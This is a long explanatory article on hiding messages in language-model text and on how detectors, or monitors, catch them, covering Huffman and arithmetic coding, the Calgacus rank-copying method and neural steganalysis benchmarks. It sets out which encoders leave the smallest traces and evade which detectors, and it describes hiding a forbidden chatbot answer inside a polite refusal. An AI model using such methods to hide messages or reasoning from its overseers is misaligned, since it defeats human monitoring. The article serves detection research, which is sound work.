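|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 10 | 0.250 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.15 | 110 | 0.125 | −0.26 |
| D | 0.05 | 111 | 0.125 | +1.32 |

The code lengths, and therefore the shares, are the same as for the set of four synonyms. A appears as often as normal, because its normal share of 0.5 is a power of one half, but D appears two and a half times as often as normal.

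Weighting the last column by how often each token occurs in a stegotext gives the divergence of stegotext relative to covertext:

0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 0.26 − 0.125 × 0.26 + 0.125 × 1.32 ≈ 0.067 bits

Like the figure for the synonym slots, this is the average evidence in a stegotext, whereas Cachin's formula averages over cover texts. If every step were like this one, 200 tokens would provide about 13 bits of evidence, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10,000 to one.

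Most of that evidence comes from the token D. In 200 tokens, D appears 10 times on average in a covertext and 25 times in a stegotext. A monitor who flags every text with at least 18 D's would catch about 95% of the stegotexts and wrongly flag about 1% of the covertexts. In practice, the candidate tokens change at every step, so the monitor needs a good estimate of the model's probabilities, ideally from the same model and prompt. Later neural classifiers learn the traces from examples instead.

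Dai and Cai proposed a version that calculates the divergence before each token and hides bits only if it is below a limit. Otherwise, it samples the token normally. The receiver can repeat the calculation to find out which tokens carry data. Hiding bits selectively reduces the trace, but it leaves some tokens without hidden data.

### Arithmetic coding

Huffman codes distort word frequencies because every code has a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding avoids this by treating the entire payload as one number between 0 and 1. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) combined arithmetic coding with GPT-2.

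Take the payload 10110000. As a binary fraction, 0.10110000 equals 0.6875. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among the candidates according to their probabilities:

- A gets 0 to 0.5
- B gets 0.5 to 0.8
- C gets 0.8 to 0.95
- D gets 0.95 to 1

The number 0.6875 lies in B's interval, so the encoder writes B. It then divides the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 in the same way, using the model's new predictions. If the probabilities stayed the same, B would get 0.65 to 0.74, and the encoder would write B again. In the third step, A would get 0.65 to 0.695, so the encoder would write A. The encoder continues until every number in the interval begins with the payload's bits. The receiver runs the same model, narrows the interval with each token, and reads off the bits.

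An encrypted payload is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so it falls in B's interval 30% of the time and in D's 5% of the time, exactly matching the model's probabilities. The average payload in this example is 1.65 bits per token, compared with 1.75 for the Huffman code, so removing the trace reduces the payload by only a tenth of a bit per token. When Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2's full vocabulary, they measured a divergence of 0.00000004 nats, or about 0.00000006 bits. Later schemes aim to preserve the distribution exactly.

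Encoders often give up part of this advantage. Using the full vocabulary is slow, requires very precise numbers, and sometimes produces a bizarre word, so Ziegler and colleagues also tried keeping only the 300 most likely tokens at each step. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) compares different encoders using a medium-sized GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The table below gives the results for messages taken from news articles. Its last column multiplies the divergence by the number of tokens needed for a 200-bit message.

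| Encoder | Bits hidden per token | Divergence per token (bits) | Evidence from a 200-bit message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks, 2 bins | 1.00 | 1.922 | 384 |
| Fixed blocks, 8 bins | 3.00 | 2.680 | 179 |
| Huffman, top 8 tokens | 2.39 | 1.015 | 85 |
| Huffman, top 128 tokens | 4.20 | 0.426 | 20 |
| Arithmetic, top 300 tokens | 3.49 | 0.209 | 12 |
| Arithmetic, top 900 tokens | 4.36 | 0.152 | 7 |
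| Self-adjusting arithmetic | 4.78 | 0.117 | 5 |

In text generators, the encoders with the highest payloads leave some of the smallest traces, whereas with synonym swaps a larger payload usually meant a larger trace. These encoders also need fewer tokens for the same message. A Huffman code with 128 candidates, for example, stays closer to the model's distribution than one with eight, because it leaves out less of the vocabulary.

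The remaining trace in arithmetic coding comes mainly from truncation, which limits the encoder to the most likely tokens. If those tokens have a combined probability of Z, the divergence for that step is −log₂ Z. A divergence of 0.152 bits means that the top 900 tokens hold roughly 90% of the probability. Ordinary sampling from the full vocabulary would pick about one token in ten from outside that list. The encoder never does, so a long text without any such token would reveal its use. But programs that write ordinary text often leave out unlikely tokens too, and if the innocent texts come from a program with the same cut-off, the absence of those tokens is no clue.

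A fixed cut-off also suits some steps better than others. After "Following the retreat", the word "of" is so likely that few alternatives matter, but after "Following the retreat of the", hundreds of words are plausible. Shen and colleagues' method chooses the shortest list that keeps the divergence below a set limit. It used 10 candidates after the first phrase and 1,059 after the second. An encoder can also bound the total divergence by shrinking the limit as the text grows. If the limit at step t is δ/t², the total stays below about 1.64δ, however long the text is.

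The measurements do not match this theory, however. The last row of the table used a limit of 0.01 bits per step, but the measured average was 0.117, more than ten times the limit. A sender who relied on the limit would have underestimated the evidence in the text.

### Why fluent text can be easier to detect

A person reading a single message notices clumsy sentences and factual errors, while a statistical test compares how often words of different probability occur. *DAIRstega* (2024) therefore treats perceptual and statistical concealment as separate requirements, and an encoder can improve one while worsening the other.

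Lowering a setting called temperature (τ) makes the text read more smoothly but increases its divergence. The encoder raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so τ = 1 changes nothing. At τ = 0.4, the probabilities of A to D go from 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.75, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.002. The encoder now picks the most likely word about three times out of four, so the text contains few surprises. But the divergence is 0.25 bits per token, almost four times that of the Huffman code, and the payload falls to 0.98 bits.

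People often choose words other than the one a language model ranks as most likely. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, analysed an *Economist* article of 1,300 tokens with Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Most tokens ranked near the top of the model's predictions, but only about 40% were its first choice. A generator that nearly always uses the first choice therefore produces text with a lower perplexity than good human prose. A monitor can detect such text by flagging unusually low perplexity, but a test that flags only high perplexity, which is enough to catch NICETEXT, would miss it.

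This conflict, called the Psic effect, became known through VAE-Stega (2021). It also works in the other direction. Lin, Luo and colleagues note in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) that hiding more bits per word can bring the statistics closer to those of the covertext while making the text chaotic. To carry more bits, the encoder has to use more unlikely words. Human writers use such words too, but the encoder doesn't always put them where they make sense.

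Ziegler and colleagues saw the same conflict when they asked crowd workers whether a generated sentence was a likely continuation of a news article. Arithmetic coding came closest to the model's distribution at τ = 1, encoding about four bits per word. But its sentences did as well as human ones only at τ = 0.4, encoding one bit per word. Huffman text diverged more from the model's distribution, yet the workers rated its sentences slightly higher than those from arithmetic coding, although the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

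In a similar test by Shen and colleagues, workers accepted 51% of the sentences from the self-adjusting encoder and 67% of the sentences that really came next in the article. They rejected the others mostly for factual errors. This is weak evidence of how well a suspicious human monitor would detect hidden messages, since the workers were judging whether a sentence was plausible and were not looking for such messages.

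Much of the conflict in these experiments comes from GPT-2, whose full distribution includes many words that make a text worse. Encoders had to avoid those words to satisfy readers. A stronger model gives such words less probability and its unaltered output reads well, so an encoder that uses arithmetic coding with it has less reason to lower the temperature.

### Hiding a text in another text of the same length

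Fluent models can also hide much longer messages. English is partly predictable, so an encoder can compress a message before hiding it. Ziegler and colleagues used the language model itself for this, running arithmetic coding backwards to turn the message into a short string of bits, then forwards to turn the bits into a different text. Because the same model handled both steps, the two texts had similar lengths. In one example, directions to a safe and its code became a passage about the leaders of North Korea.

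Norelli and Bronstein's method, Calgacus, makes the lengths equal in a simpler way. The encoder goes through the secret text and records the rank of each token in the model's predictions, where 1 is the most likely token, 2 the next, and so on. It then gives the model a secret prompt on another subject and generates a new text, each time choosing the token with the recorded rank. Here the secret text criticises Julius Caesar's government, and the prompt introduces a recipe for roast boar with mint sauce:

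| Secret text | The | current | government | has | repeatedly | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 69 | 77 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Visible text | How | lovely | served | with | sweet | roasted |

The receiver uses the same model and prompt to recover the ranks from the recipe, then regenerates the secret text from them. Encoding this message with Llama 3 8B took five seconds on a laptop.

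Norelli and Bronstein describe how a company could use this technique to evade restrictions on its chatbot. An unfiltered model answers a forbidden question, and the company hides that answer in a polite refusal from a safe model. The user then extracts it at home with an open model. In their demonstration, a user asks how to tamper with a gas meter and receives what looks like a warning about the dangers.

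The quality of the visible text depends on how well the model predicts the secret text. Ordinary prose, chess games and computer code mostly have low ranks, meaning the model considers their tokens likely, and the visible text is coherent. A string of random characters has high ranks, and a recipe generated to hide one was gibberish. A sonnet in Roman dialect also failed, and GPT-2 was not good enough for the method.

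Norelli and Bronstein think a human would find both texts plausible, but they did not test this on readers. Some of their examples contain slips that an attentive reader would notice. The recipe calls for "garlic herb crêotes", and a review of the video game Beat Saber calls it "Beat Sabrier". Such errors might seem normal on a forum but would look odd in a newspaper.

They did test whether language models could distinguish stegotexts from ordinary posts. They cut 1,000 Reddit posts to 85 tokens each and calculated their probabilities with Llama 3 8B. They then chose three posts, one of average probability, one much more probable and one much less, and hid each in 100 different texts. Unlike strings of random words, all the stegotexts had probabilities within the normal range for Reddit posts, but they were usually less probable than the post they concealed. Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model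 that was not used to write the stegotexts, showed the same gap.

A monitor who has both the original and the stegotext can therefore usually identify the original by picking the more probable text. This can fail for some prompts, which produce stegotexts about as probable as the original. A monitor also normally has only one text, and its total probability looks unremarkable.

The gap arises because the encoder follows the recorded ranks regardless of how predictable the next word is, and this is a better clue. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. A stegotext continues with "Caesar" only if the next recorded rank is 1, which happens about 40% of the time, and otherwise continues with something strange. Elsewhere the encoder uses up its rank 1s where several words would have fitted equally well.

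If ordinary text follows a 95% prediction 95% of the time, each such place in a stegotext provides on average

0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.05) ≈ 1.65 bits

of evidence. Eight of them provide about 13 bits, as much as 200 tokens in the Huffman example. Norelli and Bronstein did not build a detector of this kind, and the calculation treats the ranks as independent of the visible text. But it suggests that copying ranks leaves a much larger trace than arithmetic coding, even though the total probability of the text looks normal.

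## How do neural detectors work, and how well do they score?

Neural detectors learn from labelled examples, so the monitor doesn't need the encoder's model or prompt. During training, the detector processes thousands of covertexts and stegotexts and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output separates the two groups. Nobody has to choose the clues in advance, but it is hard to tell afterwards which ones the detector uses.

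### From text to classification

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research*, describe the usual detector as three steps:

vectors = Embed(text)

features = Network(vectors)

probability = Classifier(features)

A neural detector first replaces every word with a list of numbers, like the embeddings that monitors used against synonym swaps. The network condenses these lists into a fixed number of features, however long the text is. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The threshold for flagging a text is usually 0.5.

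Most researchers have worked on the middle step. The simplest version is TS-FCN, a fast detector from 2019 with a single fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output. As Wang and colleagues describe it, TS-FCN scores how strongly the words in a sentence are related and averages the scores. It can detect unusual combinations of words, but averaging discards most information about their order.

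### Convolutional, recurrent and graph networks

A convolutional network looks for patterns in short runs of words. *TS-CNN* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2018) turns each word into a vector of 400 numbers and slides 384 filters along the text, with 128 each for single words, pairs and triples. Each filter gives a high value wherever the text matches the pattern it has learned. The network then averages each filter's values over the whole text, which gives 384 features. NICETEXT's "bake it from him" contains pairs and triples that such filters can detect.

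TS-CNN was tested on classical Chinese poems of 20 to 56 characters from a 2017 generator. The hidden message made up 5% to 25% of the bits in the stored text. For the shortest poems with the smallest hidden messages, the perplexity test that had worked on older generators classified 52.1% correctly, barely better than guessing. TS-CNN classified 90.7% correctly, and a version that examined each line separately reached 92.9%. The decimals deserve little trust, because a few of the published figures contradict each other. For one set of poems, perfect precision and a detection rate of 87.7% should give an accuracy of 93.9%, but the published accuracy is 96.9%.

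The covertexts in this test were also unusual. They came from the same generator, run without a payload. Only the payload could vary the output from a given starting point, so without one each starting point produced a single fixed poem. TS-CNN may partly have learned to recognise those poems.

A filter that covers three words cannot connect a word with something ten words earlier. A recurrent network can, because it reads the words in order and carries a running summary from each word to the next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TS-RNN*, assume that a payload adds a small disturbance δ to the probability of each word given the words before it:

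probability in stegotext = normal probability + δ

Their network learns features that respond to the disturbances, without calculating these probabilities. A two-way version also reads the text backwards to account for the words that follow, but this changed accuracy on English text by at most one percentage point.

TS-RNN could also estimate the size of the payload. When sorting sentences into six groups, from zero to five bits per word, it had an F1 of about 0.91 on news, 0.93 on film reviews and 0.80 on tweets. It did worse than the older TS-CNN on Chinese poems. For the longest poems at the lowest payload, TS-RNN was 72% accurate and TS-CNN 86%. Both tests appear to use the same poems, since the scores for earlier detectors match exactly.

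Later designs combined these approaches or changed how the network represents a text. *A Hybrid R-BILSTM-C Neural Network Based Text Steganalysis* (2019) uses a recurrent part to capture meaning across the whole text and a convolutional part to capture relations between nearby words. Graph networks represent words as points, link related ones, and update each word's vector using its neighbours' vectors. Yan and colleagues explain that this can reveal structural irregularities that are hard to see when reading the text in sequence.

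The choice of network often makes little difference. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these networks on the same stegotexts. The convolutional, recurrent and graph networks usually scored within two points of each other, while TS-FCN scored roughly 6 to 16 points lower.

### The model that writes the text also exposes it

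Yi and colleagues therefore tried another way to improve detection, based on how closely an encoder has to follow its language model. This makes the stegotext easier to detect with that same model. At one bit per word, for example, an encoder with fixed-length codes always picks one of the model's two most likely words. Suppose a human writer picks some other word a third of the time. The chance that twenty human words in a row all come from the top two is then (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300, so a monitor with the right model would need only one sentence to detect the stegotext.

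In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on film reviews, used it to write stegotexts, and measured perplexity with the same model. A single perplexity threshold separated most of the 1,000 stegotexts at each payload from 1,000 sentences from the reviews.

Since a monitor normally lacks the encoder's model, they also tried two substitutes. A network with random weights gave stegotexts and covertexts similar perplexities. A network trained to predict the next word in 10,000 covertexts gave them clearly different perplexities, although it had never processed a stegotext. This second network had the same architecture as the encoder's model and was trained on the same collection of reviews, an advantage a real monitor might not have.

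This suggested a way to train better detectors in two stages. In the first stage, pre-training, a recurrent network learns ordinary language from covertexts alone. It either predicts each next word or compresses a sentence into one vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. In the second stage, the network keeps its weights and learns to classify labelled examples. Monitors can use this method even when they have few stegotexts, because covertexts are easy to collect.

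The sentence-reconstruction method raised accuracy modestly. Averaged over nine combinations of encoder and payload, accuracy rose from about 93.2% to 94.9% on film reviews and from 89.6% to 90.6% on tweets. With nearly three times as much pre-training text, it rose to 95.3% and 91.7%. Pre-training also made the second stage faster.

### BERT and fine-tuned Llama models

BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018, gave detectors the same kind of head start on a much larger scale, because it was trained on far more text than any steganalysis dataset contains. Its vector for a word depends on the sentence, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". This helps a detector flag words that are normal in themselves but don't fit their context. However, BERT needs more computing. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, a BERT-based detector took about 54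 seconds on data that TS-RNN processed in one to three.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, used larger models, Llama and Bloomz, with about seven billion weights each. Each prompt contains a text and a question about whether it is steganographic, and the model is trained to answer in words with the correct label. Training all the weights would take a lot of computation, so they used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. For Llama, the added weights were 0.06% of the total.

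The stegotexts came from versions of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, news and tweets. Three codes hid the messages: arithmetic coding, Huffman coding, and adaptive dynamic grouping, which sorts the possible next tokens into groups of nearly equal probability and uses the payload to select one. The covertexts were human sentences. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to chance. Afterwards, Llama correctly classified 88% to 91% of sentences from reviews and news, compared with 61% to 82% for seven older detectors.

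The older detectors did best against Huffman coding, probably because it left the largest trace. On film reviews, sentences produced with Huffman coding had an average perplexity of 119, compared with 254 for human sentences and 262 for arithmetic coding. Llama's accuracy differed by less than three points between the three codes. Adaptive grouping barely changes GPT-2's probabilities, so Llama's 89% accuracy against it suggests that Llama was detecting GPT-2's writing and not just the code.

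The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Bloomz reached 75% on tweets when it answered "yes" or "no" to a question. With 0 and 1 as labels and no question, it reached 73% if the prompt used the headings "Text" and "Label", but only 50% without them. Llama scored about 79% to 80% in all three cases. Neither model gave usable answers with "stega" and "cover" as labels. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the many meanings of "cover".

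Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, went back to the usual three steps and used Llama 2 as the network for the middle step. Their detector, LSGC, can write an answer or output a probability. The two versions were about equally accurate, but the probability version trained in half the time because it needed no long prompt and generated no text.

They tested it on VAE-Stega, the encoder behind the Psic effect, and on LLsM, a newer encoder that uses a large language model fine-tuned on text from GPT-4. The table gives accuracies for several generations of detectors. The first two columns are for VAE-Stega with arithmetic coding, and the last is for LLsM texts with mixed payloads.

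| Detector | Built on | Film reviews | Tweets | LLsM texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-FCN | Fully connected layer | 57.6% | 53.8% | 57.6% |
| R-BiLSTM-C | Recurrent and convolutional network | 64.5% | 58.8% | 62.4% |
| SSLS | BERT | 90.8% | 78.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama detector by Bai and colleagues | Llama | 92.6% | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| LSGC, probability version | Llama 2 | 97.4% | 92.4% | 67.9% |

Pre-trained models raise accuracy by up to 40 points on the VAE-Stega texts, but most of that advantage disappears on the LLsM texts. LSGC with Llama 3 reached 68.2%, so a newer model didn't help much either. With Llama 2, accuracy fell to 65.4% when LSGC used an eighth as many added weights.

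The contrast in the first two columns is partly due to the small amount of training data. Tang and colleagues trained on 1,200 examples of each kind of text, which favours detectors built on pretrained language models. Bai and colleagues trained on about ten times as many. In their test on film reviews with arithmetic coding, TS-FCN reached 73.4% and a BERT-based detector 74.4%. The two studies used different encoders, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that BERT helps most when labelled examples are scarce. Fine-tuned Llama still scored much higher, at 89.4%.

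### ChatGPT as a detector

A general chatbot can act as a detector without further training. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave ChatGPT 32 labelled examples in its prompt and asked it to classify new sentences. Bai and colleagues, who include the results for comparison, report accuracy of 66% to 70% on film reviews, 59% to 67% on news and 49% to 61% on tweets. This is close to the accuracy of some older detectors, which were trained on thousands of examples.

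ChatGPT was less useful than its accuracy suggests. For film reviews with arithmetic coding, it flagged 93% of the stegotexts, but its precision of 61% implies that it also flagged about 60% of the covertexts. It did worst on Huffman text from news and tweets, which was the easiest for the trained detectors. One possible reason is that Huffman coding produces unusually predictable sentences, which a statistical test can detect but which may look fluent to a chatbot given only a few examples.

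### Payload and text length

The next table shows how accuracy changes with payload and length. Where a row has two payloads, the two accuracies follow the same order.

| Detector | Encoder | Texts | Average length | Payload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-CNN by Yang and colleagues | 2017 poem generator | Chinese poems | 20 characters | 5%, 25% | 90.7%, 99.0% |
| TS-CNN | 2017 poem generator | Chinese poems | 56 characters | 5%, 25% | 86.1%, 99.9% |
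| Two-way TS-RNN by Yang and colleagues | Fixed blocks | Film reviews | One sentence | 1, 5 bits per word | 91.0%, 99.6% |
| Two-way TS-RNN | Fixed blocks | Tweets | One sentence | 1, 5 bits per word | 79.1%, 94.3% |
| Sentence reconstruction by Yi and colleagues | Fixed blocks | Film reviews | About 20 words | 1, 3 bits per word | 96.3%, 93.5% |
| Sentence reconstruction | Fixed blocks | Tweets | About 10 words | 1, 3 bits per word | 91.8%, 90.8% |
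| Fine-tuned Llama by Bai and colleagues | Arithmetic coding with GPT-2 | Film reviews | 26 tokens | Varies by token | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Arithmetic coding with GPT-2 | Tweets | 11 tokens | Varies by token | 79.3% |

Longer texts are generally easier to classify, as the theory predicts. For fine-tuned Llama, accuracy was below 80% for texts of fewer than 10 tokens, at least 90% above 20 tokens, and 100% above 70. The shortest texts contain almost nothing to analyse. For example, the model wrongly flagged the tweet "Yay" and missed the stegotext "Bit worried my poor pup".

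Tweets are shorter than film reviews, and people also write them in fragments and use unpredictable language. In the data of Bai and colleagues, human tweets had an average perplexity of 946, nearly four times that of film reviews, so an odd word in a tweet is weaker evidence of a hidden message. More text does not always make detection easier. At the lowest payload, TS-CNN did worse on eight-line poems than on four-line ones.

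Payload has no consistent effect on detection accuracy. Accuracy rises with payload in the tests of TS-CNN and TS-RNN but falls in those of Yi and colleagues, even though Yi and colleagues attacked the same fixed-block method as TS-RNN. The results probably differ because the tests used different covertexts. The innocent poems came from a deterministic generator, so each additional bit made the stegotexts less like them. Yi and colleagues used human sentences, and a larger payload can make a stegotext more like those.

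When a fixed-length code hides three bits per word instead of one, the encoder chooses among the model's eight most likely words rather than the top two. If a human writer goes outside those eight a tenth of the time, the chance that twenty human words all stay inside is 0.9²⁰, or about 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 3,300 for the top two. A sentence that stays on the list is therefore much weaker evidence of a hidden message. The percentages are invented, but the direction matches the fall in accuracy that Yi and colleagues measured for fixed-length codes.

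Results for LLsM are also mixed. Increasing the payload from one bit per word to two raised the accuracy of LSGC's probability version by 10 to 14 points at two of LLsM's three settings, but lowered it by about three points at the third. A detector's score at one payload therefore doesn't reliably predict its score at another unless the encoder and the source of the covertexts stay the same.

### Detectors in 2026

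Researchers have been slower to adopt large language models for detection than for encoding. In their August 2026 survey of 60 detectors, Yan and colleagues find only five suited to such models. Three are the fine-tuned Llama and Bloomz detector, the ChatGPT experiment and LSGC. The fourth combines a language model with a database of everyday facts to find logical inconsistencies in social media posts, and the fifth, from 2026, extracts several kinds of features. The survey lists three other detectors from 2026, two that use BERT and one that uses a graph network.

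The fine-tuning experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. These models are far less capable than current ones, so their scores don't indicate how well a detector built on a 2026 model would do.

Of the 60 detectors, 46 were tested on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011. Yan and colleagues also counted which detectors researchers use to show that a new encoder is hard to detect. The five most common, including TS-FCN, R-BiLSTM-C and TS-RNN, all date from 2019 or 2020. In tests by Tang and colleagues, TS-FCN and R-BiLSTM-C classified at most 65% of VAE-Stega's arithmetic-coded texts correctly, while LSGC classified at least 92% correctly. An encoder that evades only the older detectors may therefore be easy to detect with a newer one.

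## Do high scores show that a detector has found the hidden message?

Usually they don't, because in most tests people wrote the covertexts and a language model wrote the stegotexts. A detector can score well by recognising the model's prose, even if it can't tell whether the text hides a message. To measure the effect of the payload alone, researchers have to compare stegotexts with ordinary output from the same model, which few have done. In those comparisons, detectors do no better than guessing when the encoder leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

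### The standard test

Yan and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Researchers take human sentences from an existing dataset as covertexts. They then prompt a language model with the openings of those sentences, and an encoder writes the rest so that it carries a payload. Three datasets dominate:

| Dataset | Contents | Detectors tested on it, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 1.6 million tweets | 46 |
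| IMDB | Up to 50,000 film reviews | 43 |
| News | Up to 2.7 million articles and essays from 27 American publications | 31 |

None of these datasets contains stegotexts, so each research group generates its own, often with a different model and different prompts. This makes it hard to compare accuracies between papers.

Giving the two texts the same opening keeps their topics similar, but other differences remain. The model may use some words more often than people do, or drift off topic mid-sentence. Most encoders also stop as soon as they have hidden the last bit. Yan and colleagues point out that the text then breaks off unnaturally, so a detector could score well just by looking for unfinished sentences. Wang and colleagues criticise much of the field for borrowing techniques from general language processing while ignoring the changes that hiding a message causes.

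The perplexity experiments by Yi and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way, because text that a model writes without a hidden message also differs from human sentences.

### How much of the difference comes from the payload?

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, use an inequality that separates the two effects:

d(innocent texts, stegotexts) ≤ d(innocent texts, model's ordinary texts) + d(model's ordinary texts, stegotexts)

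Here d is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. The best possible detector has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2 on equal numbers of covertexts and stegotexts. The standard test measures the distance on the left, but only the last term depends on the payload.

Discop, an encoder from 2023, leaves every token exactly as likely as in the model's ordinary output, so the last term is practically zero. But a fine-tuned Llama detector built by Bai and colleagues was 85.4% accurate at telling Discop texts from human film reviews, though it was trained on no Discop texts. It flagged 76% of the stegotexts and 5% of the human sentences.

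An accuracy of 85.4% implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.854 − 1 = 0.71. If the encoder used the model's full vocabulary, all of that distance is between the human reviewers' writing and the output of GPT-2, which wrote the stegotexts. Bai and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it is hard to explain the result in any other way.

The detector's reported accuracy on Discop may be too high, because some of the test sentences may have been in its training data. It trained on 10,000 human sentences from film reviews, as many as Bai and colleagues had sampled for their whole film dataset. Their earlier detector, which they trained and tested on separate film sentences, wrongly flagged about 13% of the human ones. If this detector made the same share of errors on human sentences, its accuracy on Discop would be about 82%, still far above chance.

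### The same model with and without a payload

In a matched test, researchers give the same prompt to the same model twice. They sample normally the first time and use the payload to determine the tokens the second time. If the two texts also have the same length and sampling settings, the payload is the only systematic difference between them.

Differences in sampling settings are easy to overlook. In *OD-Stega*, Huang, Just and colleagues (2024) note that language models usually leave out the least likely tokens, whose combined probability is between 1% and 5%. Suppose the program that writes the innocent texts leaves out 2.5%, while the encoder uses the full vocabulary. One in 40 stegotext tokens would then be a token that never appears at that point in an innocent text, and about 92% of 100-token stegotexts would contain at least one. A monitor with the same model and prompt could detect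 these stegotexts easily, but only because the settings differ.

Yan and Murawaki ran a matched test with GPT-2, Meta's OPT-1.3b and Llama 2. They prompted each model with the first ten words of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and generated 5,000 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so a detector could not use an abrupt ending as a clue. The stegotexts came from two encoders that preserve the model's probabilities, their own and SparSamp (2025).

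Given the prompt "Occasionally when I get some free time, I'll do", GPT-2 continued with "some stretch and the lights rise over me" when there was no hidden message, and with "something that uses all of those sensors scanned at the bottom" when there was one. Both continuations are strange, so a reader can't tell by strangeness which one carries the message.

The detectors were BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a closely related model. Across all 18 combinations of detector, model and encoder, accuracy was between 47.6% and 52.6%. Guessing on a test set of 1,000 texts would usually give between 47% and 53%. Three human judges did no better, with accuracies between 46.6% and 50.6%.

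The researchers trained these detectors only briefly, updating the weights at most about 60 times over 20 passes through the data in batches of 2,048 texts. They also did not check whether the same detectors could catch an encoder that does leave a trace. The experiment agrees with their proof that their encoder preserves the model's probabilities, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

Huang and colleagues ran such a check. Their encoder deliberately distorts the model's probabilities to hide more bits. At each token, it allows a KL divergence of up to C times the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, so there is no deliberate distortion when C = 0. For that setting, they trained a Llama detector on 500 stegotexts and 500 ordinary texts from the same model, then tested it on the same number of new texts. It classified about 50% of them correctly.

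They then trained three detectors on stegotexts with ten levels of distortion and on 4,000 ordinary texts from the models. The detectors were TS-FCN, the fast detector with a single layer; SeSy, which combines features of meaning and sentence structure; and the fine-tuned Llama detector. At C = 0.05, the encoder could hide up to 55% more bits. Above that level, SeSy and the Llama detector were more than 70% accurate on texts of 25 tokens, while TS-FCN had difficulty reaching 70% even at C = 0.1. Detection became harder with less distortion, and as C approached zero, the detectors flagged stegotexts about as often as ordinary model output.

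The size of the trace explains much of this. Yan and Murawaki measured an entropy of about 3.5 bits per token for Llama 2, the model that Huang and colleagues used. At C = 0.01, a text of 25 tokens therefore provides roughly

25 × 0.01 × 3.5 ≈ 0.9 bits

of evidence, compared with 4.4 bits at C = 0.05. These detectors can find a hidden message when the encoder changes the probabilities enough. Their scores against human covertexts don't measure that ability.

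The next table shows results for both kinds of test. The tests with human covertexts compare film reviews with stegotexts made by arithmetic coding with GPT-2. The matched tests use encoders that add no deliberate distortion.

| Detector | Accuracy with human covertexts | Accuracy with covertexts from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 89.4% | About 50% |
| BERT-based | 74.4% | 48.1% to 50.9% |

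The drops of about 39 and 25 points are only a rough guide, because the two columns come from different studies, which used different models and amounts of training data. A better experiment would compare the same stegotexts with both kinds of covertext, which neither matched study did.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, also compare clean and encoded responses from the same models, using encoders that alter the text. TS-CNN's test on Chinese poems used machine-written covertexts too, but its fixed poems were not a fair match. There is no matched result for TS-RNN, R-BiLSTM-C, the pre-trained networks of Yi and colleagues, or LSGC, so it is unknown how much of their accuracy comes from the payload.

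### When training and test texts come from different sources

Someone monitoring text rarely knows exactly what kind they will have to inspect. To study this problem, Bai and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of texts and tested it on other combinations of source and coding method. The stegotexts in the training mixture were 10,000 film-review sentences generated with arithmetic coding and 5,000 tweets generated with Huffman coding. The covertexts were equal numbers of human-written sentences from the same sources. The last column shows the accuracy of their Llama detectors trained on exactly the kind of text in the test.

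| Test texts | Encoder | Mixed training | Training on the same kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Arithmetic coding | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| News | Huffman coding | 77.3% | 90.0% |
| News | Adaptive grouping | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Tweets | Arithmetic coding | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Tweets | Huffman coding | 80.1% | 82.4% |
| Tweets | Adaptive grouping | 78.5% | 78.4% |

The mixed detector had never trained on news, and its accuracy on news was 7 to 13 points lower. On tweets it lost about two points at most, even with adaptive grouping, an encoder missing from its training data. Detectors that Bai and colleagues trained on a single dataset or encoder showed a similar pattern. Llama lost almost nothing when they switched between arithmetic coding and adaptive grouping, but a lot between datasets.

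We would expect this result if the detector mainly distinguishes GPT-2's prose from human prose, because a new code changes GPT-2's writing only slightly, whereas people write very differently in tweets and in news articles. The result doesn't prove this explanation, since arithmetic coding and adaptive grouping might leave similar traces in the text.

The mixed detector's accuracy varied with the source of the text on two further datasets. It was 94% to 98% accurate on a second collection of film reviews, but only 73% to 77% accurate on a dataset called Commonsense, where it flagged 22.5% of the human sentences. A fragment that would be suspicious in a film review may be normal in other kinds of text.

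Wang, Du and Liu found the same problem in synonym-swap detectors when they tested the detectors on a different kind of text than they had used in training.

### What image steganalysis learned about mismatch

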